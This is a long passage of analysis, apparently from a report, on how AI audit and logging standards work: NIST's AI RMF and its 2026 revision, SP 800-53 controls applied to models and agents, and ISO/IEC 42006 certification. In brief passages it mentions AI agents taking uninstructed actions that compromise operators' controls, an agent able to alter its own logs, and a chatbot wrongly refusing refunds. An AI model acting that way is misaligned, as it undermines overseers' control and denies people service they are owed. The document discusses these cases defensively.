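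NIST has since drafted a framework for designing AI evaluations, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (NIST AI 200-2). It released the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In four stages, an organisation builds its own assessment from several test events and tools, each producing data on something it wants to measure. An auditor could use the resulting plan to see why a vendor chose each test. However, the organisation still sets the objectives, so a vendor that never made performance on children's X-rays an objective could presumably complete all four stages without testing its system on any.

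### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to one of the framework's outcomes.

Some of the actions are more specific about records than anything in version 1.0. The profile suggests a retention policy that preserves test history. It also suggests that inventory entries for generative systems include data provenance and the versions of the underlying models. A hospital that used a language model to draft discharge letters would then know which version it was running, if it kept the inventory up to date. It would still need a log or a dated history of changes to find out which version had drafted a particular letter.

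"Information integrity" is one of the 12 risks. The profile takes its description of the term from a 2022 White House research roadmap. Information has high integrity if, among other things, it separates fact from fiction and opinion, acknowledges uncertainty and can be linked to its original source. Generative AI threatens this by making convincing falsehoods easy to produce. The profile's example is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly moved the stock market.

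Information integrity differs from the integrity of records, since an unaltered copy of the Pentagon image is still false. Conversely, if someone copies an accurate test report by hand and corrects its spelling, the contents remain true, but the new file's checksum will not match the original's. An auditor can check a file's integrity with software in a second, whereas finding out whether its content is true may take an expert a week.

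Content provenance is the profile's other main theme here. Producers can attach metadata that records the creator, the time and any edits, hide a watermark in the content, or store a digital fingerprint for matching later copies. However, a screenshot does not keep the metadata, heavy editing can destroy a watermark, and a fingerprint is useful only to someone with access to the database that holds the original.

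Information integrity depends partly on the integrity of provenance records. Suppose the furniture retailer uses AI to generate a picture of a sofa and attaches signed metadata stating which model made it and when. A customer can verify that nobody has altered the picture since the retailer signed it, but not that the real sofa is the same shade of green. If anyone could edit the metadata unnoticed, the customer could not even trust the statement that AI had made the picture.

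The profile recommends keeping a tamper-proof history of each time someone generates, modifies or shares content. Version 1.0 of the framework recommends nothing as strict for an organisation's own records of tests and model changes. This is odd, since a hospital patient is more likely to need the log behind an urgency score than the history of a picture.

### An attempt to measure the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify what such documents omit. They audited the AI RMF alongside a data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns across the three and scored them on risk severity, potential for attack, the share of concerns that a document leaves unresolved, and root causes.

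By the study's count, the AI RMF fails to address 69.23% of the risks identified. The ICO toolkit had the largest gap, with 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved, and ALTAI had the highest attack potential score, at 0.51. According to the study, weak implementation guidance is a root cause for both the AI RMF and the ICO toolkit.

The criticism of NIST's guidance is fair, and the example of Measure 2.1 supports it. The percentages deserve less confidence, because they depend on experts' judgements about what counts as a concern, how serious it is and whether the text deals with it. Suppose reviewers find 20 serious concerns in a framework and judge that 14 are unresolved, a gap of 70%. If a second group judged two of those 14 to be resolved, the gap would fall to 60%. Reporting such figures to two decimal places overstates their precision. A stronger test would have separate groups score the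 same text independently and publish how often they agreed.

The AI RMF also deliberately refers readers to other NIST publications for security controls, so a topic that the comparison counts as missing may appear in SP 800-53. An organisation that uses both documents could therefore have a much smaller gap than the study suggests. An organisation that uses only the AI RMF could have a larger gap, because it may select only some of the framework's outcomes. Researchers would have to compare security incidents at organisations that use different frameworks to find out how much the gaps matter.

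### The 2026 revision

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

This instruction has little direct effect on record-keeping. None of the 72 outcomes mentions misinformation or climate change, although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. Diversity appears in several places, including Govern 3, which prioritizes workforce diversity and inclusion, and Map 1.2, which calls for the people who establish a system's context to reflect demographic diversity and broad expertise. The inventory, test records, monitoring, independent assessors and security evaluations do not depend on any of this wording.

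Map 1.2 could still matter to an auditor because it also calls for the organisation to document who took part. That request would remain if NIST deleted only the reference to demographic diversity, but deleting the whole outcome would remove one of the framework's few requests for a record of the people behind a decision. Such a record would show, for instance, whether any radiologist had helped to define the X-ray model's purpose.

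If NIST extended the instruction to the Generative AI Profile, it would have a greater effect there, since the Profile's section on information integrity is largely about misinformation. The guidance on content provenance is more likely to remain, because provenance also helps to detect fraud and fake evidence. The Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline for forensic work.

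NIST (2026) announced a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026 and invited public comment. The draft renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework. SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's official name for all AI since 29 September 2026, so the new title does not signal a shift in focus to AI that surpasses human intelligence. By the end of September, NIST had also renamed its AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the framework under its old title.

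The version number suggests a substantial rewrite, because under the numbering rules in version 1.0 the first digit changes only with a major revision. Deleting a few references would more naturally have produced version 1.1. The draft also comes earlier than it had to, since NIST had planned a formal review by 2028. The picture accompanying the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

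The announcement does not show how the draft treats documentation, traceability or independent review, so it cannot be used to compare the draft with version 1.0 on those points. Auditors would benefit most from an outcome that links each result to the model version that produced it. It would also help if, at least for high-risk systems, colleagues from another department could no longer take the place of assessors from outside the organisation. Hospitals, vendors and auditors can ask for both changes during the comment period.

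Version 1.0 remains the current edition until NIST finishes the revision. Organisations that refer to the framework should check their wording, because a contract requiring a supplier to follow "the NIST AI RMF" may become ambiguous when version 2.0 is final. A contract that cites Measure 2.1 should also name version 1.0, because in the new edition that number could refer to a different outcome or not exist. Some state laws also name the framework, and courts may have to decide which edition applies.

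## NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001: controls that protect logs, data and models

An auditor who works from the AI Risk Management Framework has to write most of the test criteria. SP 800-53 supplies far more of the wording, because its controls require specific actions, such as recording certain facts in every log entry or alerting someone when a log is changed without permission. The catalogue dates from 2005 and covers every kind of information system, from phones to weapons systems. Its logging controls don't mention AI, so an organisation has to work out how they apply to a model. ISO/IEC 27001 covers many of the same topics for organisations that want a certificate.

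### The catalogue and who must use it

NIST groups the controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AU for Audit and Accountability. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that make them stricter. Most also have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires an organisation to keep its audit records for a period it defines.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a circular from the White House budget office make the controls mandatory for federal information systems. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), these include systems that contractors operate for an agency, so a company that runs a benefits chatbot for an agency has to apply the controls. National security systems follow separate rules. NIST encourages state governments and private companies, such as the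 furniture retailer, to use the catalogue, but they don't have to unless a contract or another law requires it.

To choose controls, agencies rate the harm a security failure could do as low, moderate or high, start from the matching baseline in a companion document, SP 800-53B, and then adjust it. FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, assigns controls to classes of service. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists 56 controls and enhancements in that family. Cryptographic protection of logs and non-repudiation apply only to Class D, which has the longest list, so a Class C service can meet its list without signing log entries.

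### Applying the controls to AI

An AI system adds four things to protect: the training data, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the prompts that developers and users give a language model, and an agent's tool calls, which are the instructions it uses to operate other software. The furniture retailer's chatbot makes a tool call whenever it issues a refund through the payment system.

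The table gives examples of how an organisation might apply the main controls. NIST has not finished its own guidance on this.

| Control | Training data | Model weights | Prompts | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging (AU-2, AU-12) | Log additions, deletions and relabelling | Log each time someone copies, loads or replaces them | Log every prompt that leads to a decision | Log every call, including those that fail |
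| Record content (AU-3) | File, editor and change | Checksum and the account that loaded them | User, model version and a reference to the text | Agent, tool, instruction and result |
| Time stamps (AU-8) | When a file entered the dataset | When a version went live | When the prompt arrived | The exact order of the calls |
| Protection of records (AU-9) | Data engineers can't edit the log of their own work | The log is on a different machine from the model | Few people can read the stored text | The agent can't change past entries |
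| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | Signed approval of each dataset | Signed release | Proof of who changed the standing instructions | A separate signing key for each agent |
| Retention (AU-11) | While any model trained on the data is in use | While anyone may dispute a result | The same | The same |
| Integrity checks (SI-7) | Compare checksums before training | Compare checksums at each loading | Compare the standing instructions with the approved copy | Check that nobody has altered the tool |
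| Provenance (SR-4) | Source and earlier holders | Developer and any base model | Author of each template | Supplier and version of each tool |
| Change control (CM-3) | Approve new sources | Test and approve each replacement | Review each edit to the standing instructions | Approve each new tool or permission |

**Choosing events.** Under AU-2, the organisation lists the types of event its system can log, chooses which to log, and explains why the choice is adequate for investigating incidents. NIST's examples are mostly security events, such as password changes, failed logins and the use of administrator privileges. If the retailer logged only these, it would have a record of who signed in to the chatbot's server but not of the refund decisions. An assessor could object that this log would not help the retailer investigate a wrongly refused refund.

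**Content.** AU-3 requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects associated with it. A model is arguably an associated object, so a log of X-ray scores would have to identify the model. That is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but it's unclear whether the product's name would be enough. An organisation can remove the doubt by using enhancement AU-3(1), which lets it specify additional fields, to require the model version.

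**Time.** AU-8 requires timestamps to use Coordinated Universal Time or have a known offset from it, so the hospital's nine-hour wait would not look like eight hours when the clocks change. The organisation decides how precise the timestamps must be. An agent can make several tool calls in one second, so if the retailer records only whole seconds, it may not know whether the chatbot checked an order before or after paying the refund.

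AU-9 requires the organisation to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. Its enhancements add measures such as write-once media, storage on a separate machine, digital signatures, or a rule that two people must approve a deletion. Another enhancement restricts who may manage the logging. NIST explains that people with privileged access who are themselves subject to an audit could switch off the logging or alter the records.

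The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If the retailer gives its chatbot administrator rights on the server that holds the chatbot's log, an auditor can't rely on the log, even if the chatbot has never altered it. The retailer can fix this fairly cheaply by sending each entry to a separate machine on which the chatbot has no account.

**Non-repudiation.** AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. FedRAMP's minimum list of actions includes adding, changing, deleting and approving data. If each agent has its own key, the retailer can show which one signed a refund instruction. But the signature doesn't show that the employee responsible for the agent wanted the refund or knew about it, so if the employee's approval matters, the employee has to sign as well.

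AU-11, the SP 800-53 control on retaining audit records, does not set a number of days, and FedRAMP leaves the period blank too. But the period must be long enough to support investigations after an incident and to meet any legal requirements. If a hospital deletes its logs after thirty days and patients typically complain after three months, an assessor has a stronger argument against that policy under AU-11 than under ISO/IEC 42001.

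Two other controls in the family involve harder choices for AI. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, and one enhancement shuts the system down, fully or partly, unless there is another way to log. A shutdown makes sense for a chatbot that pays refunds, since customers can wait an hour. It could be dangerous for X-ray triage, so a backup log would be better for the hospital. AU-14 lets authorised people record the full content of a user's session, which for a chatbot means the whole conversation. The organisation must consult its lawyers when it develops and uses such recording. None of the FedRAMP classes requires AU-14.

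### Integrity checks, provenance and change control

Besides the AU family, which protects audit records, SP 800-53 has families that protect what those records describe. SI-7 requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information it specifies, and to respond when the tools find any. The organisation should list model weights by name, because people could dispute whether a general entry such as "application software" covers them.

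With such a check, the hospital's server would calculate a checksum each time it loaded the X-ray model and compare it with the checksum of the approved version. The engineer's unannounced replacement would have set off an alert the first time the server loaded it. Models that keep learning in use are harder to check, because their weights change legitimately. For these models, the organisation needs to approve a new reference checksum at set points and record who approved it.

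A checksum shows only that a file has not changed since the checksum was calculated. If an attacker adds mislabelled X-rays to the training set before then, every later check will still pass. Provenance records can help an investigator find out which supplier sent the mislabelled images and which other datasets include images from the same source. SR-4 requires the organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data it specifies.

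CM-3 requires the organisation to decide which changes need control, review each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, document the decision and keep a record of the change. For a language model, the controlled changes should include edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write. Adding "refuse if in doubt" to a chatbot's system prompt could affect more customers than a new version of the model. Strict control over the model's weights gives little protection if staff can edit the system prompt on an ordinary settings page without approval.

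The baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems include SI-7 and CM-3, but no baseline includes SR-4, the provenance control. An agency that wants to trace its training data therefore has to add SR-4 itself.

### Examine, interview, test

SP 800-53A contains an assessment procedure for each control in the catalogue. An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test mechanisms. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, a vendor's summary, assessors have to choose a method because it suits the objective, not because it is convenient. Interviews are quick, but an administrator's assurance that nobody can edit the log is weak evidence.

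To assess AU-9 at the retailer, an assessor might proceed as follows:

1. Examine the list of accounts that can change the log or its settings, and compare it with the list of people who are supposed to have that access.
2. Interview an administrator about who receives alerts, and ask the recipient what happened after the last one.
3. Test the protection by trying to delete a dummy entry with an ordinary employee's account, and then with the chatbot's own account.
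4. Make an unauthorised change on a copy of the system and see whether the alert arrives.

Each step can produce a result that contradicts the retailer's claims. Measure 2.8 of the AI RMF, by contrast, calls for an organisation to examine and document risks to transparency and accountability. An assessor can read the document and talk to whoever wrote it, but has no mechanism to test.

The blanks limit this advantage, because an assessor can establish that the retailer keeps its logs for the ninety days it specified but needs judgement to decide whether ninety days is enough. The procedures are also customisable, as NIST's Victoria Pillitteri writes in the abstract of SP 800-53A, so two assessors may test the same control to different depths. In its announcement of the draft, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST rejects checklists,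 "simple pass/fail results" and paperwork produced only to pass an audit.

### The ISO/IEC 27001 controls

ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same method as ISO/IEC 42001 to information security risks, with its own Annex A and Statement of Applicability. Annex A words its 93 controls as requirements, using "shall" (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/IEC 27002 repeats them with "should" and adds advice. The IT auditors' association ISACA explains that organisations can use ISO/IEC 27002 when they put the controls into practice. The full guidance is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), which is identical to ISO/IEC 27002.

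**Logging (8.15).** Organisations should produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events. The guidance suggests recording fields such as user IDs, times, devices and network addresses. Users, including administrators, should not be able to delete or deactivate logs of their own activities. To prevent tampering, ISO suggests cryptographic hashing, files that allow only additions, or a public transparency file, where outsiders can see the entries and notice changes.

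ISO also advises organisations to remove identifying details, where possible, before sending logs to a vendor for troubleshooting. But if the hospital deletes the image numbers instead of replacing them with codes, the vendor can't tell it which patients received a faulty score.

**Clock synchronisation (8.17).** The organisation should synchronise its clocks to approved time sources. In NIST SP 800-53, AU-8 covers only the timestamps, and SC-45 covers synchronisation. Cloud services make synchronisation difficult because the customer may not control the vendor's clock. ISO advises monitoring each service's clock and recording the difference. If the vendor's clock runs forty seconds behind the hospital's, an X-ray can appear to have a score before the radiographer took it, and the recorded difference explains why.

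**Collection of evidence (5.28).** The organisation needs procedures to identify, collect, acquire and preserve evidence of security events. It should be able to show that records are complete and untampered with, that copies match the originals, and that the system which produced the evidence was operating correctly at the time. An AI system can operate correctly and still give inaccurate output. The X-ray model could run without any fault and give a collapsed lung a low score, so the hospital could show that its logging worked but would have to report the model's accuracy separately.

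ISO warns that somebody may destroy evidence, by accident or on purpose, before anyone realises how serious an event is. Hospital staff should therefore be able to stop routinely deleting logs as soon as a patient is harmed, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether there will be a case.

**Protection of records (5.33).** Organisations should protect records from loss, destruction, falsification, and unauthorised access or release. They should draw up a retention schedule and keep the software and cryptographic keys needed to read the records for as long as they keep the records themselves.

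Open Security Architecture's unofficial comparison, *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, pairs most of the AU family with these four ISO controls but lists no counterpart for AU-10 on non-repudiation. ISO's wording is also generally looser. For example, AU-3 requires all six kinds of information, while ISO suggests fields "as applicable".

ISO's guidance addresses the hospital's original problem better. The guidance on installing software (8.19) advises organisations to keep an audit log of all updates to operational software and to archive old versions with their settings. The guidance on configuration (8.9) recommends logging every configuration change. An engineer who followed either would have recorded the new X-ray model. Because this is guidance, a missing update log isn't automatically a nonconformity, but the hospital would have to show an auditor some other way of managing installations securely.

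### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), in line with the executive order on the official name for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses the overlays will cover: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST states that organisations won't be required to use the overlays.

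The project is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment near the end of 2025, then by June 2026. As of 20 October, the project page still had only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports under the number IR 8605, with the one on agents last, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

The outline uses two examples, software that predicts when machines will need maintenance and software that screens job applicants. Some of its advice would help an auditor. Under AC-6, on least privilege, it suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline, model in use and monitoring agent a separate identity. An auditor could then tell from a log whether the screening model or the training software had opened an applicant's file. Under CM-2, the record of a system's approved configuration would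 also cover its data pipelines and model settings. Under CM-4, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and under SI-4(2) it suggests monitoring all activity associated with a model once it is in use.

The outline's eleven worked examples add explanation to the controls and, in one case, suggest how to fill in a blank in a control, but none changes a control's wording. An assessor could use the explanation to argue that CM-2 covers model settings, but the organisation could reply that the requirement has not changed.

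The outline gives only titles for the controls that matter most here. Its list of proposed additions includes AU-2, AU-6 (on reviewing logs), CM-3, SI-7 and SR-4 but doesn't explain how they apply to a model, and the list omits AU-10. NIST also assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, which is reasonable for a federal agency but unrealistic for many private companies. A retailer that adopted only the overlay might get advice on reviewing logs but lack the controls that protect them.

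SP 800-218A, published in 2024, gives developers of generative models guidance on protecting training data and weights from unauthorised changes and on tracking where data came from. It extends NIST's secure software practices to AI, and NIST plans to draw on it for the overlays.

In a separate project, NIST is applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST (2026) received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Participants at a January workshop stressed that they needed practical resources for implementation as well as advice on managing risk across a company. NIST held further working sessions in May towards the next draft. The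 Cybersecurity Framework consists of outcomes, so an auditor who uses the profile will probably still need SP 800-53 for specific controls to test.

### Evidence after an incident

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The incidents included attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of the workshop report IR 8621, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the activities for future work, and also mentions sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. All three would matter to the hospital, which may hold the log of a faulty score while the vendor holds the model that produced it.

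NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans to update existing advice on cyberattacks and to address misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Guidance on less serious failures, such as a chatbot wrongly refusing refunds, may therefore take some time.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. (The NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity.) One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and another is to validate and secure the monitors. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little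 supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

### What a secure log leaves out

AU-3 requires audit records to contain six kinds of information, but not the reason for an event. If the chatbot refuses a refund for a mattress, a perfect log shows which agent refused, when, for which customer and with which version of the model, but not why. A digital signature shows only that nobody has edited the entry since.

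The retailer could also log the reasoning that some language models write out before they act. This reasoning is often useful, but it is also model output and may omit what determined the decision. Signing it proves that the model produced the text, but doesn't prove that the text correctly explains the decision.

A better way to investigate is to rerun the model with the stored prompt, the same weights and the same settings, changing one detail at a time. For example, if a customer mentioned an illness to a chatbot, the auditor can remove that sentence and compare the results. The auditor runs each version 100 times because many language models choose their words partly at random. If the chatbot refuses 90 times with the sentence and 10 times without it, the mention of illness clearly affected the result, although the auditor still can't say how the model used it.

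This experiment depends on the controls for integrity and change, because without them the auditor can't be sure that the model being tested is the one that refused the refund. Someone must also have kept the old version. If the vendor runs the model and retires versions after a year, the retailer should secure a contractual right to later tests in advance.

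## ISO/IEC 42006: how certification auditors must work

A certification auditor does not have to rerun or test a model, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system. NABCB's checklist for certifiers reproduces most clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 (the general rules, from 2015) and ISO/IEC 42006 (the additional rules for AI). JSA's draft of *JIS Q 42006*, a Japanese standard identical to ISO/IEC 42006, also contains that standard's annexes.

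When ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, BSI (2025) presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, and many of them also developed AI. BSI sells certification, so it gains if buyers avoid cheaper, less careful competitors, but its concern is reasonable because anyone can issue a certificate.

### From application to stage 2

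If the X-ray vendor applies for a certificate, it tells the certifier what scope it wants, which sites and outsourced processes are involved, and whether a consultant helped to build its management system. The certifier also asks whether any records, source code or raw data will be unavailable to its auditors. If it can't audit the vendor adequately without them, the audit has to wait until the vendor arranges access.

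In stage 1, the auditors study the documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. They report on whether the vendor is ready for stage 2 and warn it about anything that could become a nonconformity then. If the vendor has adopted the control on event logs but has not decided what to log, the certifier may postpone stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and sample records. For example, they might pick four of the vendor's twelve releases and ask to see the approval for each. If the vendor forgot to approve one of the twelve, a random sample of four has a one in three chance of including it. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the vendor that they have seen only a sample and that this leaves some uncertainty.

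### Major and minor nonconformities

Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, which keeps them from auditing their own advice a year later. They can also note "opportunities for improvement", but may not record a nonconformity as one.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. A single release that lacks an approval because the responsible manager was ill that day is probably a minor nonconformity. It is major if all four releases lack one and the engineers have never heard of the approval procedure. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also count together as a major one.

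Before the certifier can issue a certificate, the vendor must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier can't verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the vendor's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified vendor may still have known gaps in its records. The auditors decide whether a nonconformity is major or minor. Their decision can delay the certificate by months, and they work for a certifier that the vendor is paying.

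### The decision and the next three years

The auditors recommend whether to certify, but someone who did not take part in the audit must make the decision. Under ISO/IEC 42006, whoever reviews the audit report must meet the same selection criteria as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have less specialized knowledge, provided someone else did the review. Both work from the auditors' report, so they can catch a weak argument but not a problem in records the auditors never opened.

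A certificate lasts up to three years, with surveillance audits every year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the client's use of the certificate in advertising, but not necessarily the whole management system. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says a surveillance audit takes two to five days or more. If the audit team leader is satisfied, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without an independent review, unless there is a major nonconformity.

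A vendor that updates its model every month will release about twelve versions between visits. It must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, but a new model version may not count as one. For high-risk AI and sensitive purposes such as health, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to agree extra surveillance with the client, which can include indicators that prompt an additional audit. The X-ray vendor might agree to report any month in which its model missed more than 5 of every 100 collapsed lungs.

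Recertification in the third year covers all the requirements again. The certificate lapses if, by the expiry date, the certifier has not verified that the vendor has corrected every major nonconformity. The certifier can restore it within six months if the vendor completes the outstanding work. Otherwise, the certifier must repeat at least stage 2.

### Who may audit AI

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

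An auditor could have spent that one year on chatbots and know little about medical images, so ISO/IEC 42006 sets many of its requirements for the team as a whole. Together, the auditors must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and be competent to cover the client's scope. They must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. A team auditing the hospital should be able to trace the nine-hour wait to the missing rule about model versions.

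Team leaders normally need supervised experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits of information security management can count instead, so a leader may be new to auditing AI management. Without this exception, hardly anyone would have qualified in 2025.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them something else. It may teach public courses that contain only generic information. It may hire individual outside auditors, but it may not outsource the audit to another company.

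### How long the audit takes

The calculation starts with the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in the AI life cycle, and with the organisation's role. A producer designs and develops AI. These are some of the starting values in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, in auditor days of eight hours:

| People involved | Producer | Provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
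| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 86–125 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |

Part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. The audit firm Sensiba tells clients in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* to include third-party vendors as well, but a note in the JSA text excludes external service providers.

Five factors can lengthen the audit: the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive systems, third-party contracts, and controls beyond those in ISO/IEC 42001. Annex B suggests how much time to add for each. Suppose the X-ray vendor has 60 people working on a single product:

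| Item | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| 60 people, producer | 10.0 |
| A second regulatory framework, because it sells in Japan as well as the EU | + 1.0 |
| One high-risk system (the suggested range is 0.5 to 2.0) | + 1.5 |
| Seven third-party contracts, two more than the basic time covers | + 0.2 |
| One control of its own | + 0.1 |
| Total | 12.8 |

Two auditors would need about six and a half days. They should normally spend at least 70% of their combined time, or about nine auditor days, examining the vendor, in person or remotely, and the rest planning and writing. Surveillance would take roughly a third of the total each year (4.3 auditor days), and recertification at least two thirds (8.5 auditor days).

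Annex B also offers a second method, which scores the business and its AI systems and adjusts the starting value by a percentage. For the same vendor, it gives an increase of between 10% and 50%, or 11 to 15 days. Two certifiers could therefore follow the guidance correctly and quote audit times four days apart, which gives a client that wants a cheap certificate a reason to choose the shorter audit. The method also rewards some companies for leaving controls out, because a company in an unregulated sector with a few low-risk systems can get a reduction of up to 30% if it adopts fewer controls than ISO/IEC 42001 lists.

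Headcount is convenient because a certifier can check it, but it is a poor measure of how many people the AI affects. In one worked example in Annex B, all 10,500 employees of a company use an AI system that tracks their working hours and efficiency. Only 427 of them count as involved in the AI life cycle, and the audit takes 12 days, including one for a second regulatory framework. The effect on employees' rights adds no audit time, because the basic time already covers one sensitive purpose. In another example, the audit of a five-person maker of medical AI takes 10.3 days, which seems a better match for the risk.

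### What the certificate states

A certificate lists the organisation and its sites, the standard, the certifier, the scope, the dates of issue and expiry, and the version of the Statement of Applicability. It must also state, as Auditdata's does, that it does not authorise product labelling. The vendor may not put the certification mark on its software or packaging, or imply in its advertising that the certifier has approved a product.

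The auditors may ask for the X-ray model's test report to check whether the vendor followed its own test procedure, even if that procedure is lenient. According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit", so a certificate does not show that the vendor obeys the AI Act.

Testing a product requires a different kind of certification, under ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid examining the same things twice, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) and the introduction to the Japanese text.

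### How a narrow scope can mislead

Suppose the vendor also sells appointment-booking software, developed by a team in Rotterdam. The vendor has that team's management system certified and announces on its website, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001". The auditors have never visited the office where the X-ray team works, but a hospital shopping for an X-ray model reads the announcement and assumes that they have looked at how the vendor tests and updates the model.

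The certifier must ensure that the scope on the certificate is not misleading or ambiguous and that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor could not have its booking software certified and leave out the process for updating it. If the booking team shares servers with the X-ray team, the risk assessment must cover that connection. But the vendor may choose which products to include, so a certificate for the booking software alone would be valid.

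The sentence on the vendor's website is a problem because clients may not imply that certification covers activities outside its scope. The certifier should ask the vendor to correct it, but someone has to notice it first. The hospital can protect itself by asking for the certificate and checking that it names the product and the office where the vendor develops it, and that it includes the word "development". The certificate template in ISO/IEC 42006 has no line for the organisation's role, so the scope statement may be the only clue to whether the vendor develops AI or only uses it.

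### Sanctions and what the public can see

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Ground | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a certificate | Certifier | Serious or persistent failure, or refusal to allow audits on time | Status, on request |
| Reduction of scope | Certifier | Serious or persistent failure in one part of the scope | Current scope, on request |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | Certifier | Failure to fix the problem in the time allowed | Status, on request |
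| Suspension or withdrawal of accreditation | Accreditation body | The certifier doesn't meet the rules for certifiers | Depends on the accreditation body |

A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, although a client can ask it to limit this information in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. The certifier does not have to publish a list of suspended clients. A hospital that checked its vendor's certificate in March would not hear of a suspension in June unless it asked again. Even then, the certifier would not give the reason unless the client agreed or the law required it, because audit findings are confidential.

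Outsiders can complain to the certifier. If the patient who waited nine hours complained about a certified hospital, the certifier would have to consider whether the hospital's management system was working, and could send auditors at short notice. The certifier, the hospital and the patient would decide together whether to make the outcome public. The complaint process would not compensate the patient. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent for injury, damage and financial loss, but this covers the certifiers' own failings, not faulty products.

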